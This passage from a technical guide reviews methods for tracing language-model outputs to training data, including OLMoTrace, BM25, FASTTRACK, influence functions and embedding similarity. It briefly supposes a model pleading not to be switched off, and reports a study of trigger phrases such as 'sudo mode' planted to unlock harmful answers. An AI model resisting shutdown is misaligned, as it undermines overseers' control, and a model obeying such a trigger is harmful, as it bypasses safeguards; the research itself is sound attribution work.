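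### How often the documents are relevant

Liu and colleagues tested the ranking on 98 conversations between Ai2 staff and OLMo models. A human expert rated the top five documents for each conversation on a scale from 0 to 3. For a question about breast cancer symptoms, a passage on heart attack symptoms would get 0, one on cancer in general 1, one on a side effect of breast cancer treatment 2, and one on a symptom specific to breast cancer 3.

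The expert rated only an early version of the tool. The researchers then had GPT-4o rate the same results, and used its ratings to choose better settings:

| Version of the tool | Judge | First document | Average of top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | human expert | 1.90 | 1.43 |
| Early | GPT-4o | 1.73 | 1.28 |
| Final | GPT-4o | 1.82 | 1.50 |

The human and GPT-4o ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same ranking of documents. That is good agreement, but the researchers had chosen the judge model and its instructions to agree with the expert. They then tuned the tool to raise GPT-4o's ratings, so some of the gain from 1.28 to 1.50 may reflect what GPT-4o rates highly. A human rating of the final version would show how much.

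Choosing spans by unigram probability, rather than keeping the longest ones, raised the share of first documents that GPT-4o scored 2 or 3 from 57 to 64 percent. Giving BM25 more of the text around each match also helped, while adding the user's prompt to the query made almost no difference.

In the final version, 63 percent of the first documents and 55 percent of the top five scored a 2 or a 3. So in more than a third of conversations, the first document was about another subject or too general to be useful. The scale measures only whether the topic is right, so a page arguing that the model's claim is false could score a 3.

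### Models the tool covers

OLMoTrace launched in April 2025 with support for OLMo 2 32B Instruct, OLMo 2 13B Instruct and OLMoE 1B-7B Instruct. Ai2 announced support for Olmo 3 in November 2025, and as of December 2026 that appears to be the newest model family with announced support. Ai2 added Olmo 3.1 to the Ai2 Playground, its online demo, in December 2025, but didn't mention tracing in the announcement. The quickest way to check whether a model is supported is to run a prompt in the Playground and look for a "Show OLMoTrace" button under the answer.

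Researchers can trace an Olmo 3 answer in the Playground, but infini-gram has no public index for Olmo 3, so they would have to build one to run their own queries on the model's training text. The core code is open source and works for any model whose full training corpus is available.

### Searching only where the model was sure

OLMoTrace selects spans by how rare their words are, without using the probabilities the model assigned when generating them. Another option is to search only for passages whose tokens had very high probabilities, on the theory that this is a sign of recitation. Researchers express these probabilities as perplexity, which for a single token is one divided by its probability, so a token with a probability of 0.9 has a perplexity of 1.11.

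Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, tested this theory on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. They took short quotations from Wikipedia articles on cryptography, drugs, genetics and nuclear physics, and had the model continue each one five times, producing 800 continuations. They then looked for runs of at least six tokens in which every token had a probability of 0.9 or more. These runs averaged 12 to 14 tokens. The researchers split them into overlapping six-token windows, so a nine-token run gave four windows, and searched for each window in the Pile, Pythia's training corpus.

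Of the 4,701 windows, only 41 percent were in the Pile:

| Topic | Windows | Found in the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 988 | 67% |
| Cryptography | 1,336 | 38% |
| Genetics | 1,337 | 36% |
| Nuclear physics | 1,040 | 25% |
| All | 4,701 | 41% |

Wuhrmann and colleagues suggest that drugs did best because the Pile has a lot of biomedical literature, which repeats long drug names. Changing the model's size or the randomness of its output made little difference; on genetics, for example, the share stayed between 28 and 36 percent.

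Two flaws in the setup bias the 41 percent figure in opposite directions. Pythia and the index use different tokenizers, so the search may have missed some windows that are in the Pile. The prompts also came from Wikipedia articles in the Pile, and 21 percent of the windows repeated part of the prompt. If all of those repeats were among the matches, only about a quarter of the other windows had a match.

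A model can give its next six tokens a probability close to 1 even if they never appeared together in its training data, because context can make a phrase predictable. For example, after text that introduces a decryption key, a model can predict "to decrypt the" with fairly high confidence. The 41 percent figure would be more informative alongside the same figure for windows the model predicted with less confidence. That comparison would show whether higher confidence makes a match more likely.

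The method helps reduce the amount of reading. Depending on the topic, 17 to 24 percent of the windows occurred between 1 and 49 times in the Pile, few enough for a person to look at every occurrence. But it requires the model's token probabilities, so it doesn't work on an answer copied from a chat window.

### Allowing different words

An exact search fails if one word differs. SoftMatcha was an early attempt to allow for substituted words when searching a large corpus. It combined an inverted index with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. Its search time grew in proportion to the size of the corpus, and in later tests it couldn't handle more than 50 billion tokens.

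*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) replaced the inverted index with a suffix array. A suffix array can look up only one exact phrase at a time, which is a problem because a query can have a huge number of variants. If each word in a ten-word query has 20 acceptable substitutes, there are about 10 trillion variants.

The program avoids checking most variants by building them one word at a time. For the query "olympics gold medal", it lists the words close to "olympics" and keeps those that occur in the corpus. It then extends each with words close to "gold", discards the pairs that don't occur, and does the same with "medal". Once it discards a pair, it doesn't have to check any longer phrase that starts with that pair. DJ Search saves time for the same reason.

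To score a variant, the program computes the cosine similarity $c_i$ between each word in the query and its replacement, and combines them:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \log_{\beta}\Big(1+\sum_i \big(\beta^{\,1-c_i}-1\big)\Big), \qquad \beta = 10{,}000$$

A match's score is slightly below the similarity of its least similar pair of words. For example, "bronze medals" scores 0.62 as a match for "gold medal", because "gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63 and "medal" and "medals" have a similarity of 0.85. The program can also insert or delete words, with a small penalty for a word like "the" and a larger one for an informative word.

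Yoneda and colleagues tested the program on FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus with 1.4 trillion tokens, using 400 English queries of up to ten tokens. Half of the searches took less than 90 milliseconds, and 95 percent took less than 278. The index and the text together take up 21.6 terabytes. The program also speeds up exact lookups by keeping a coarse table of contents in memory. The table shows which block of the index to read, so a lookup takes one disk read instead of dozens. Exact lookups were 33 times as fast as infini-gram's on the same machine.

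These times are for short queries. A 450-token answer has perhaps 340 words, so searching every ten-word window in turn would take about half a minute. That is slower than OLMoTrace but still practical for a single answer.

The benefit of soft matching over exact matching depends on the phrase. "Olympics gold medalist" occurs 838 times in FineWeb-Edu, while "olympic gold medalist", which an exact search for the first phrase would miss, occurs 95,816 times. The gain was small for whole test questions. When Yoneda and colleagues searched for 2,564 benchmark questions, exact matching flagged 338 as present in the corpus, and soft matching flagged 36 more. They read these 36 and confirmed 29, of which 18 were the same question with small changes such as an extra comma, and 11 were the same problem with different numbers.

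A soft match needs more careful reading than an exact one, because words that appear in similar contexts can have different meanings. "Olympics silver medalist" scores 0.85 as a match for "olympics gold medalist", higher than "olympic gold medallist" at 0.82, even though silver is the wrong medal and "medallist" is the British spelling. Soft matching also compares text word by word, in roughly the same order, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States". In the toy corpus about the Space Needle, a loose enough search for "The Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair" could return the sentence about the Eiffel Tower and 1889, which has the same structure, but would probably miss "Seattle put up the Space Needle for the world's fair it held in 1962", which states the same fact.

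## Ranking training documents by shared words

BM25 scores documents by the query words they contain. Unlike a phrase search, it ignores the order and position of those words. With an inverted index, it can rank a whole corpus.

### The formula

BM25 belongs to a family of formulas called TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. Term frequency is the number of times a word occurs in a document. Inverse document frequency, or IDF, is a weight that grows as the number of documents containing the word shrinks. The simplest TF-IDF score multiplies the two for each query word and adds up the products. It has two faults. A document that repeats "needle" fifty times scores fifty times as high for that word as a document that uses it once, and long documents score well just because they contain more words.

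BM25 corrects both. It comes in several versions, and most people meet the one in Lucene, the open-source library underneath Elasticsearch. Lù (2024), in *BM25S*, writes it in essentially this form:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

$$\text{IDF}(t)=\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n(t)+0.5}{n(t)+0.5}\right)$$

Here f(t,d) is the number of times word t occurs in document d, |d| is the document's length in words, and L is the average document length. N is the number of documents in the corpus, and n(t) is the number that contain t. The sum runs over the words of the query, so a word that occurs twice in the query counts twice.

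The IDF is very close to ln(N/n). A word found in one out of ten documents gets a weight of 2.3, and a word found in one out of a thousand gets 6.9. The 1 inside the logarithm matters only for very common words. Without it, a word found in more than half of the documents would have a negative weight, so containing "the" would lower a document's score. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) notes that Lucene's version prevents negative weights.

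The fraction limits how much repeating a word can raise a document's score, an effect called saturation. In a document of average length, with k₁ at 1.2, a word that occurs once adds 45 percent of its IDF to the score. With two occurrences it adds 63 percent, and with ten it adds 89 percent, but it never adds the full IDF, however often it occurs. A larger k₁ makes the percentage rise more slowly.

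The other setting, b, controls length normalization and ranges from 0, which ignores length, to 1. At 0.75, a word that occurs once contributes 32 percent of its IDF to the score of a document twice the average length, compared with 45 percent for a document of average length. Apache Lucene's *Class BM25Similarity* lists defaults of 1.2 for k1 and 0.75 for b.

### Three documents, one query

Suppose a model completes "The Space Needle opened in" with "1962", and the whole sentence is the query. The corpus has a million short documents with an average length of eight words. In this made-up corpus, "needle" occurs in 100 documents, "1962" in 1,000, "space" in 2,000, "opened" in 5,000, "in" in 300,000 and "the" in 600,000. Three of the documents are about the Space Needle:

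- One states the fact: "The Space Needle opened in Seattle in 1962."
- One contradicts it: "The Space Needle opened in 1964."
- One paraphrases it: "Seattle's Needle has welcomed visitors since 1962."

With Lucene's default settings, the query words contribute these amounts:

| Query word | IDF | States | Contradicts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0 |
| space | 6.21 | 2.82 | 3.15 | 0 |
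| needle | 9.21 | 4.18 | 4.66 | 4.41 |
| opened | 5.30 | 2.41 | 2.68 | 0 |
| in | 1.20 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 1962 | 6.91 | 3.14 | 0 | 3.31 |
| **Total** | | **13.5** | **11.4** | **7.7** |

The document that states the fact ranks first. Three quarters of its score comes from "space", "needle" and "1962", the words that identify the fact. BM25 works well for statements about named people, places and dates because few documents contain the same combination of rare words as the statement, and those that do are usually about the same subject.

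The other two documents are in the wrong order. The one with the false date ranks above the one with the true date because BM25 doesn't match "welcomed visitors" with "opened", and it treats a wrong year the same as a missing one. A denial such as "The Space Needle never opened in 1962" would score 14.1 and rank first, since it contains every word of the query and is one word shorter than the true sentence.

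### Prompt, answer or both

A user has to choose which words to put in the query. The next table shows the same three documents and an unrelated sentence, "The hotel opened in 1962," under four queries.

| Query | States | Contradicts | Paraphrases | Hotel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 10.4 | 11.4 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Answer only | 3.1 | 0 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Both | 13.5 | 11.4 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| Both, "1962" counted three times | 19.8 | 11.4 | 14.3 | 14.9 |

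If the query is only the prompt, the false sentence ranks first, since nothing in the query favors one year over another. If the query is only the answer, the text about the hotel ranks first. Using both is the sensible default for a short factual answer. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022), which introduced fact tracing as a benchmark task, used both. Anders and colleagues also joined the prompt to the response.

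Long answers, by contrast, usually repeat the subject of the prompt. *DebugLM* (2026), which tries to identify which of several datasets taught a model a response, compares only the response with the training data so that the prompt's words don't dominate the score. This makes sense when many prompts share a template. If every prompt begins "You are a helpful assistant", training examples that begin the same way will score higher when the query includes the prompt.

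Giving the answer's words extra weight is a compromise. Lucene has a "boost" factor for this, and *BM25 Query Augmentation Learned End-to-End* (2023) notes that the search toolkit Pyserini lets users rescale the IDFs directly. Typing a word three times in the query also triples its weight in the formula above. In the example, tripling the weight of "1962" ranks the paraphrase above the false sentence, but it also ranks the text about the hotel above the paraphrase. Extra weight therefore helps most when the answer is a rare name, and least when it is a year or country that thousands of unrelated documents mention. It can't help with denials, because they also contain the answer.

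The wording of the rest of the prompt matters less. Chang and colleagues wrote three templates for each kind of fact. For birthplaces, these were "[name] was born in the city of:", "[name] was born in" and "The birthplace of [name] is". BM25's MRR stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 across the templates, which changed only fairly common words and kept the name and the answer the same.

### Passages and settings

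Long documents can rank too low or too high. If a page ten times the average length states the fact once, each matching word adds only about 10 percent of its IDF to the score, so the page may rank below a short one that only half matches. A long page can also rank too high because it contains the query's words in unrelated paragraphs, such as "space" in one about parking and "needle" in one about knitting. Splitting pages into passages fixes both problems but can separate a fact from its subject. If the second passage of an article says "It opened in 1962" and the name appears only in the first, neither passage matches well.

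Researchers have ranked texts of different lengths. Akyürek and colleagues scored single sentences, and Anders and colleagues scored only the first 300 tokens of each document. Chang and colleagues ranked whole C4 passages of up to 2,048 tokens, then split them into sentences and used a judge model to check three sentences at a time for the fact. For web pages, overlapping passages of a few hundred words are probably the safest choice, each with the page title copied into it.

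The version of BM25 hardly matters. Lù compared five versions on BEIR, a collection of search benchmarks, and their average scores ranged from 39.5 to 39.9 on a scale of 0 to 100. Stemming, which reduces "opened" and "opens" to "open", added 1.3 points. Removing stop words, very common words such as "the", changed the average by only 0.1. Removing them is a bad idea for tracing, though, because Lucene's standard English list includes "no" and "not", so "was not built" and "was built" become the same text.

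The values of k₁ and b can matter a lot. When Lù lowered k₁ from 1.2 to 0.9 and b from 0.75 to 0.4, the score on FEVER, where the task is to find Wikipedia pages that bear on a factual claim, rose from 50.3 to 63.8. The score on ArguAna, where the task is to find counterarguments, fell from 48.7 to 40.8. Fact tracing is much more like FEVER than ArguAna, so the lower values are worth trying.

### How FASTTRACK checks for support

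BM25 measures resemblance, and Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *FASTTRACK*, set out to measure support instead. Their method has a language model read candidate training examples and decide whether each one supports the claim. Reading a whole corpus this way would cost too much, so they first organize it:

1. An embedding model turns each training example into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups similar examples. It keeps splitting the groups until none has more than 100 examples.
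2. GPT-4 reads each group and labels it with five to ten keywords.
3. When a query arrives, the program picks the groups whose keywords roughly match it.
4. GPT-4 reads the examples in those groups, 15 at a time, and gives each a 1 if it supports the claim and a 0 if it doesn't.

The first two steps happen once, before any queries. The output is a set of supporting examples, with no ranking.

Chen and colleagues illustrate BM25's failures with the claim that the network of Alloy Digital, a media company, reached more than 100 million unique visitors a month. BM25's first result gave a figure of 221 million, which supports the claim. Its second gave 95 million, which contradicts it. Its third was about an unrelated franchise that had sold more than 26 million units. It presumably ranked so high because it shares "more than" and "million" with the claim, and the corpus had only 10,000 entries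 to choose from.

This claim comes from VitaminC, a dataset built from Wikipedia revisions in which similar sentences support and refute the same claim. Chen and colleagues compared the methods by F1, which combines precision (the share of returned examples that support the claim) and recall (the share of supporting examples returned). On VitaminC, BM25 scored 0.55 and FASTTRACK 0.91. On a benchmark built from Wikipedia sentences without planted contradictions, BM25 scored 0.40 and FASTTRACK 0.72. FASTTRACK's scores are 65 and 80 percent higher than BM25's, although Chen and colleagues claim a gain of more than 100 percent in their abstract.

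The researchers also ran the Wikipedia queries through an automatic paraphraser and repeated the BM25 search:

| Results returned | Precision, original | Precision, paraphrased | Recall, original | Recall, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 25 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

FASTTRACK's precision and recall stayed at 0.81 and 0.69.

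The drop for BM25 is real, but a well-configured search would probably drop less. Chen and colleagues split the text only at spaces, so "1962" and "1962." with a period count as different words, and they don't describe any stemming. An automatic paraphraser may also change names, whereas the rewritten templates of Chang and colleagues kept them. A user who keeps names and numbers intact should see a smaller drop.

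FASTTRACK makes errors too. GPT-4 rejected a passage about the Premier of Taiwan as support for a claim about the President of the Executive Yuan, though both titles refer to the same office. It also accepted a report of 182 COVID-19 cases in Kerala on March 28 as proof that there had been more than 20 by March 14.

The keyword step, which comes before GPT-4 reads anything, causes a larger loss. On the Wikipedia benchmark, it selected groups that contained only 83 percent of the supporting examples when three different clusterings were combined, and 65 percent with one clustering. If only a few examples in a group concern a fact, the keywords may leave that fact out. The largest corpus in these tests had 100,000 entries, so performance on billions of documents is unknown.

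A language model could also judge BM25's top hundred results, which would be much easier to set up on a large corpus. It would filter out the contradictions and the hotels, but it couldn't recover a paraphrase that BM25 had ranked below the top hundred.

### Filtering with words, ranking with gradients

Search engines routinely use a fast search to narrow the candidates for a slower method, and researchers have adopted this approach for gradient-based attribution. *CRAFT* (2026) reports that computing TF-IDF vectors, which are based on word counts, for 33 million English-Hindi sentence pairs took 16 minutes on a CPU, while computing embeddings took 265 minutes on a GPU. Ranking the results is also manageable at scale. A BM25 engine normally scores every document that contains at least one query word, but *Hierarchical BM25* (2026) describes pruning methods that speed this up without changing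 the results.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used such a filter on models with up to 52 billion parameters. To avoid computing a gradient for every sequence in the pretraining corpus, they scored the sequences by shared tokens, kept the top 10,000 and computed influence only for those.

The filter, called TF-IDF in the paper, is a simplified BM25 that records only whether a token occurs in a sequence, not how often. The fraction in the formula then equals 1 for every token that is present, so a sequence's score is the sum of the IDFs of the query tokens it contains. The filter omits length normalization, which is unnecessary because every sequence in the experiments is 512 tokens long.

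Grosse and colleagues say that the filter "significantly biases the results". If two queries lead to different influential sequences, the model may have learned the two answers in different ways, or the filter may have let through different candidates. A worse problem is that the filter hides the cases they most wanted to find, in which a model generalizes between texts that are related in meaning but share few words. Suppose a model pleads not to be switched off. A novel in which a prisoner begs for his life might have influenced that answer, but the filter would drop the novel because the two share few uncommon words. The final list would contain only texts about machines and switches, and a reader could easily conclude that the model was imitating stories about robots.

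Anders and colleagues measured how much a filter of this kind misses. They estimated the influence of 100,000 web documents on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's responses to 100 prompts, without filtering, and then checked where BM25 ranked the 100 most influential documents for each response. A filter that kept BM25's top 1,000 documents, or 1 percent of this corpus, would have retained only 28 percent of the most influential ones, and a filter that kept the top 20,000 would have retained about 65 percent. A filter that keeps 10,000 sequences from a full pretraining corpus is far stricter than either.

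Anders and colleagues also tested how well each method could tell the other's top documents from random ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Influence scores reached 0.83 at identifying BM25's top documents, but BM25 reached only 0.63 at identifying the influential ones. The documents BM25 selects therefore tend to be influential, but it misses many other influential documents. The paper still recommends filtering with BM25 and refining with influence as a good tradeoff between computation and accuracy. That is reasonable for finding a few influential documents, but not for learning which kinds of document matter.

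Many of the prompts were open-ended, such as "A cat's favorite activity is usually", and the losses may be smaller for facts about named people and places.

To avoid the filter, Grosse and colleagues scanned unfiltered sequences for many queries at once. They compressed the query gradients, with negligible error, so that hundreds fit in memory and a single pass over the data could handle them all. Some of their analyses draw on more than 5 million sequences, about 2.6 billion tokens. This is only a sample of a pretraining corpus, so it can miss the most influential document. But a random sample doesn't select documents by their wording, so it gives a fair picture of the kinds of text that have influence. Chang and colleagues later removed the filter with TrackStar, which scores every passage in C4.

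Akyürek and colleagues kept the filter but made it harmless for comparing methods. For each query, they built a candidate set from BM25's top 100 results, 100 examples with the same answer, 100 random examples and every example known to state the fact, so the filter can't remove a correct example. Each method also ranks fewer wrong examples than it would in the full corpus, so its MRR can't be lower than it would be on the full corpus. A method that loses to BM25 on this set would therefore also lose on the full corpus.

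That solution requires knowing the correct documents in advance, and someone tracing a new output doesn't know them. They can still use random examples to check a shared-word filter, by computing influence for a few thousand documents chosen at random from the rest of the corpus. If some of these score as high as the filtered candidates, the filter is missing influential documents, and their share of the sample gives a rough estimate of how many.

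## Ranking training documents by embedding similarity

An embedding search compares vectors that a neural network computes from each text, so it can find paraphrases that BM25, which matches words, ranks low. "The Space Needle opened in 1962" and "Seattle's Needle has welcomed visitors since 1962" can have similar vectors even though they share only two words. The meaning of a close match depends on which network computed the vectors.

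### Vectors from the traced model or from an encoder

Each layer of a language model computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token and passes it to the next layer. The last layer's hidden states determine the probabilities for the next token. A program can measure how similar a training document is to an output by running the traced model on both and comparing their hidden states. Researchers call this representation similarity, or RepSim.

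The alternative is a text encoder, a separate network trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. If two models give the same answer, an encoder returns the same documents for both, even if only one model trained on them, whereas ranking by hidden states can return different documents for each. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) ranks training examples by how similarly the model represents them and its output. The paper does not claim that the examples influenced the output.

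Even hidden states may depend little on what a model learned. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, checked this by ranking training examples twice, once with a trained classifier and once with a copy whose parameters were random. A method fails the test if the two rankings are nearly the same, because training then had little effect on them. Vectors from the last hidden layer passed, but vectors that joined all the hidden layers failed, probably because the early layers keep much of the raw input. A separate encoder fails by definition, because its ranking doesn't involve the traced model.

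### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The dot product multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

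Dividing the dot product by the vectors' lengths, called normalization, can change the ranking. Suppose the output's vector is (3, 4) and two documents have the vectors (4, 3) and (40, −9). The dot products are 24 and 84, so the second document ranks first without normalization. The output's vector has length 5, and the documents' vectors have lengths 5 and 41. The cosines are therefore 0.96 and 0.41, so the first document ranks first with normalization. Without it, a few documents with very long vectors can rank near the top for almost every query.

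### Layers, passages and search

Embeddings are most commonly taken from the last layer, but another layer may work better. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compares layers by testing how well a document's ten nearest neighbors predict which group of sources it came from. This test favors a layer that separates kinds of text, such as mathematics and safety refusals. Someone tracing facts could instead check, on known pairs of paraphrases, which layer most often ranks a passage's paraphrase first.

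A text also has one hidden state per token, and the program has to reduce these to a single vector. In a typical language model, each hidden state reflects only the tokens up to that point, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole text. Using that state works well for fine-tuning examples that end with the response, but less well for web pages. If a page ends in a copyright notice, for example, its last hidden state mostly helps predict what follows the notice. Averaging over all tokens avoids this problem but dilutes short facts. In a 500-token passage, a 15-token sentence contributes 3 percent of the average. As with BM25, splitting documents into short passages helps.

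Storing embeddings is rarely an obstacle. GTE-Small, an encoder with 30 million parameters, produces 384 numbers per text. At two bytes per number, vectors for the 365 million passages of C4 would take 280 gigabytes, compared with 87 terabytes for TrackStar's gradients. Llama 2 7B's hidden states have 4,096 numbers each, so storing one per passage would take 3 terabytes.

Comparing a query with every vector is slow, so large systems use approximate search. They group the vectors into clusters in advance and search only the clusters closest to the query. This can miss a close document in a skipped cluster. Running some queries with both exact and approximate search on a sample of the corpus shows how often that happens.

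### Early tests on classifiers

The first careful comparisons with influence functions used classifiers, which choose a label rather than generate text. Hanawa and colleagues used image, text and tabular data. They first tested whether the top-ranked training example had the same class as the test example. For the second test, they randomly merged the original classes into two new ones, so that cats and airplanes might share a label, and trained the classifier on the new labels. They then checked whether the top-ranked example came from the same original class as the test example.

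| Method | Same class | Same original class after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs, cosine | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Last hidden layer, cosine | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| All hidden layers, cosine | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Influence functions | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gradients, dot product | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Gradients, cosine | 0.996 | 0.75 |

Hidden states did far better than influence functions, but normalized gradients did best. Influence functions are a kind of dot product, and Hanawa and colleagues found that a few training examples with very long gradient vectors dominated the resulting rankings. After the classes were merged, the last hidden layer did barely better than the raw inputs. It seems to keep what the classifier needs to choose a label and lose much of the other information.

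These tests measure whether an explanation looks sensible to a user. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) also measured influence, by removing the top-ranked examples and retraining classifiers built on BERT, an early language model. On movie-review sentiment, removing 500 examples lowered the probability of the original prediction by 0.43 to 0.54 with similarity methods and 0.53 with influence functions, compared with 0.02 for random examples. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, influence functions had a larger effect at 500 examples (0.41 against 0.27 to 0.31), but similarity methods had a larger effect at 50.

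Similarity was therefore competitive with influence functions and much faster. Processing the 1,821 sentiment test examples would take about 0.2 seconds with similarity and six days with influence functions computed over the top five layers. However, the two methods' rankings of the training examples were only modestly correlated.

The same study shows that an encoder can miss training examples that may explain a classifier's errors. Classifiers trained on the second task often learn the shortcut of predicting that one sentence follows from another when the two share many words. For test pairs that their classifier got wrong in this way, Pezeshkpour and colleagues looked for training pairs that could have taught it the shortcut. The average word overlap was 0.56 in the pairs that hidden states ranked first, 0.38 in those the encoder ranked first and 0.40 in random pairs. The encoder's vectors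 contain no information about the classifier, so they can't reflect a shortcut it learned.

### Hidden states against influence functions

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to models that generate text. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on small datasets with known classes, then compared three gradient methods with RepSim, which used the last token's hidden state in the final layer. The table gives the percentage of test examples whose top-ranked training example had the right class.

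| Right class | Llama: RepSim | Llama: best gradient method | Mistral: RepSim | Mistral: best gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, 20 examples among 250 | 97.7 | 7.3 | 96.0 | 21.2 |
| Same emotion, of 5 | 88.5 | 33.2 | 92.2 | 43.8 |
| Same change to a sentence, of 10 | 100 | 39.0 | 100 | 54.1 |
| Same type of arithmetic problem, of 10 | 100 | 99.0 | 100 | 96.0 |
| Same trigger phrase, of 5 | 100 | 42.6 | 95.7 | 20.0 |

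The sentence changes were operations such as replacing every vowel with an asterisk. The trigger phrases, such as "sudo mode", unlocked harmful answers.

RepSim performed best in every comparison, but its lead is less useful for cleaning data than the first row suggests. Li and colleagues also measured how many of the 20 harmful examples appeared in the top 20 results. RepSim found 51 percent on Llama but only 16 percent on Mistral, where a random ranking would find 8 percent. Deleting RepSim's top 20 results would therefore leave most of Mistral's harmful examples in place.

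The gradient methods may also have been weak baselines. Li and colleagues showed that the usual approximations can make the inverse Hessian almost irrelevant, reducing an influence function to little more than a dot product of gradients. None of the three methods normalized the gradients, the step that had made a large difference for Hanawa and colleagues.

The larger problem is that the researchers assumed the influential examples were those in the right class. They tested this assumption by fine-tuning models only on the examples each method selected. RepSim's selections gave better results on emotions and sentence changes, and about the same on arithmetic. This shows that RepSim picks useful training data for a task, but not that the original model relied on those examples.

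### Training vectors to predict influence

Neither hidden states nor ordinary encoders come from a network trained to find influential documents. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, trained an encoder to do that. Their method, AirRep, starts from GTE-Small and works as follows:

1. Draw 100 random subsets of 1,000 examples from a pool of 100,000.
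2. Fine-tune a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on each subset and record its loss on 10,000 other examples.
3. Repeat with new pools until there are 10,000 fine-tuned models.
4. Train the encoder to give a subset a higher score for an example if training on that subset led to a lower loss on it.

The score for a test example x and a subset S is

$$f(x,S)=e(x)\cdot\sum_{i}\alpha_i\,e(z_i)$$

Here e(x) is the encoder's vector for the test example, and e(zᵢ) is its vector for a training example in the subset. The weights αᵢ sum to 1 and are largest for training examples whose vectors have a large dot product with e(x), positive or negative. A few relevant examples can therefore outweigh hundreds of irrelevant ones.

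To evaluate the methods, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 new subsets of each of four datasets. They then computed the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between a method's predictions and the actual losses. In the table, 100 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance.

| Method | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, last layer | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 11.9 | 3.9 |
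| GTE-Small | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 26.8 | 7.7 |
| TF-IDF | 2.5 | 7.2 | 5.2 | 24.9 | 10.0 |
| LoGra (gradients) | 19.8 | 12.4 | 14.9 | 26.8 | 18.5 |
| AirRep | 21.1 | 22.6 | 15.1 | 46.1 | 26.2 |

Hidden states and GTE-Small were close to chance on the first three datasets, which contain many kinds of instructions and tasks. GTE-Small matched the gradient method on SafeRLHF, where responses are labeled safe or unsafe, probably because the texts there differ in ways that an encoder detects easily. AirRep did best on every dataset, though an average of 26 is still a weak correlation.

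AirRep is also fast. Sun and colleagues estimate that 24 GPU-hours are enough to train the encoder and process more than 100 million examples, compared with about 2 million for LoGra. At that rate, processing the 3.2 billion documents behind OLMo-2-32B-Instruct would take about a month on one GPU, or more if the documents are longer than the fine-tuning examples. Nobody knows whether the method would work on these documents, since Sun and colleagues tested it only on fine-tuning.

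AirRep's vectors still come from a separate encoder. The encoder trained on results from the 0.5-billion-parameter model also worked for models of up to 7 billion parameters, so it seems to have learned which texts generally help with which others. Like any encoder, it would return the same documents for two models that gave the same answer.

### Fabricated articles and disguised questions

Someone tracing a fact needs the document that states it, rather than one of the same class. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) built a test for this from 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and events. They trained nine models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters on the articles and on rewritten versions, then asked questions about the articles and searched for the source of each answer.

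They made the search difficult by disguising the questions and by writing "anti-documents", which keep an article's subject and much of its wording but remove or change the facts that answer the questions. The table shows recall@10, here the percentage of answers for which the top ten results included the article or a rewrite that preserved its facts.

| Question | Best of 11 existing methods | Trained ranker |
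|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 77.2 |
| Content words replaced with unrelated ones | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 59.2 |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0 | 17.7 |

Nine of the eleven existing methods compare embeddings, and the other two estimate the overlap in short runs of tokens. None of the eleven uses BM25 or gradients. The figures in the first column are higher than a user could expect, because they come from whichever method did best for each model and type of question, which a user wouldn't know in advance. On Llama 3.1 8B, an encoder called BGE found the source of 33 percent of answers to plain questions if the query included the question, and 4 percent if it didn't. With replaced words, including the question lowered the figure from 37 to 13 percent.

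The last column shows results for a small network that the researchers trained to match answers with articles. They used the anti-documents as examples of wrong matches and tested the network on articles it hadn't seen. The network can take hidden states, an encoder's vectors or both as input. The encoder's vectors worked best for plain questions. For questions with replaced words, hidden states were more than three times as good, presumably because they depend less on the wording.

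This ranker is hard to reproduce for an ordinary model because training it requires thousands of answers with known sources. The test may also be flawed, because the models' training text appears to have included the anti-documents. A wrong answer could have come from an anti-document, and a method that ranked it first would have received no credit.

### Neighbors that share a format

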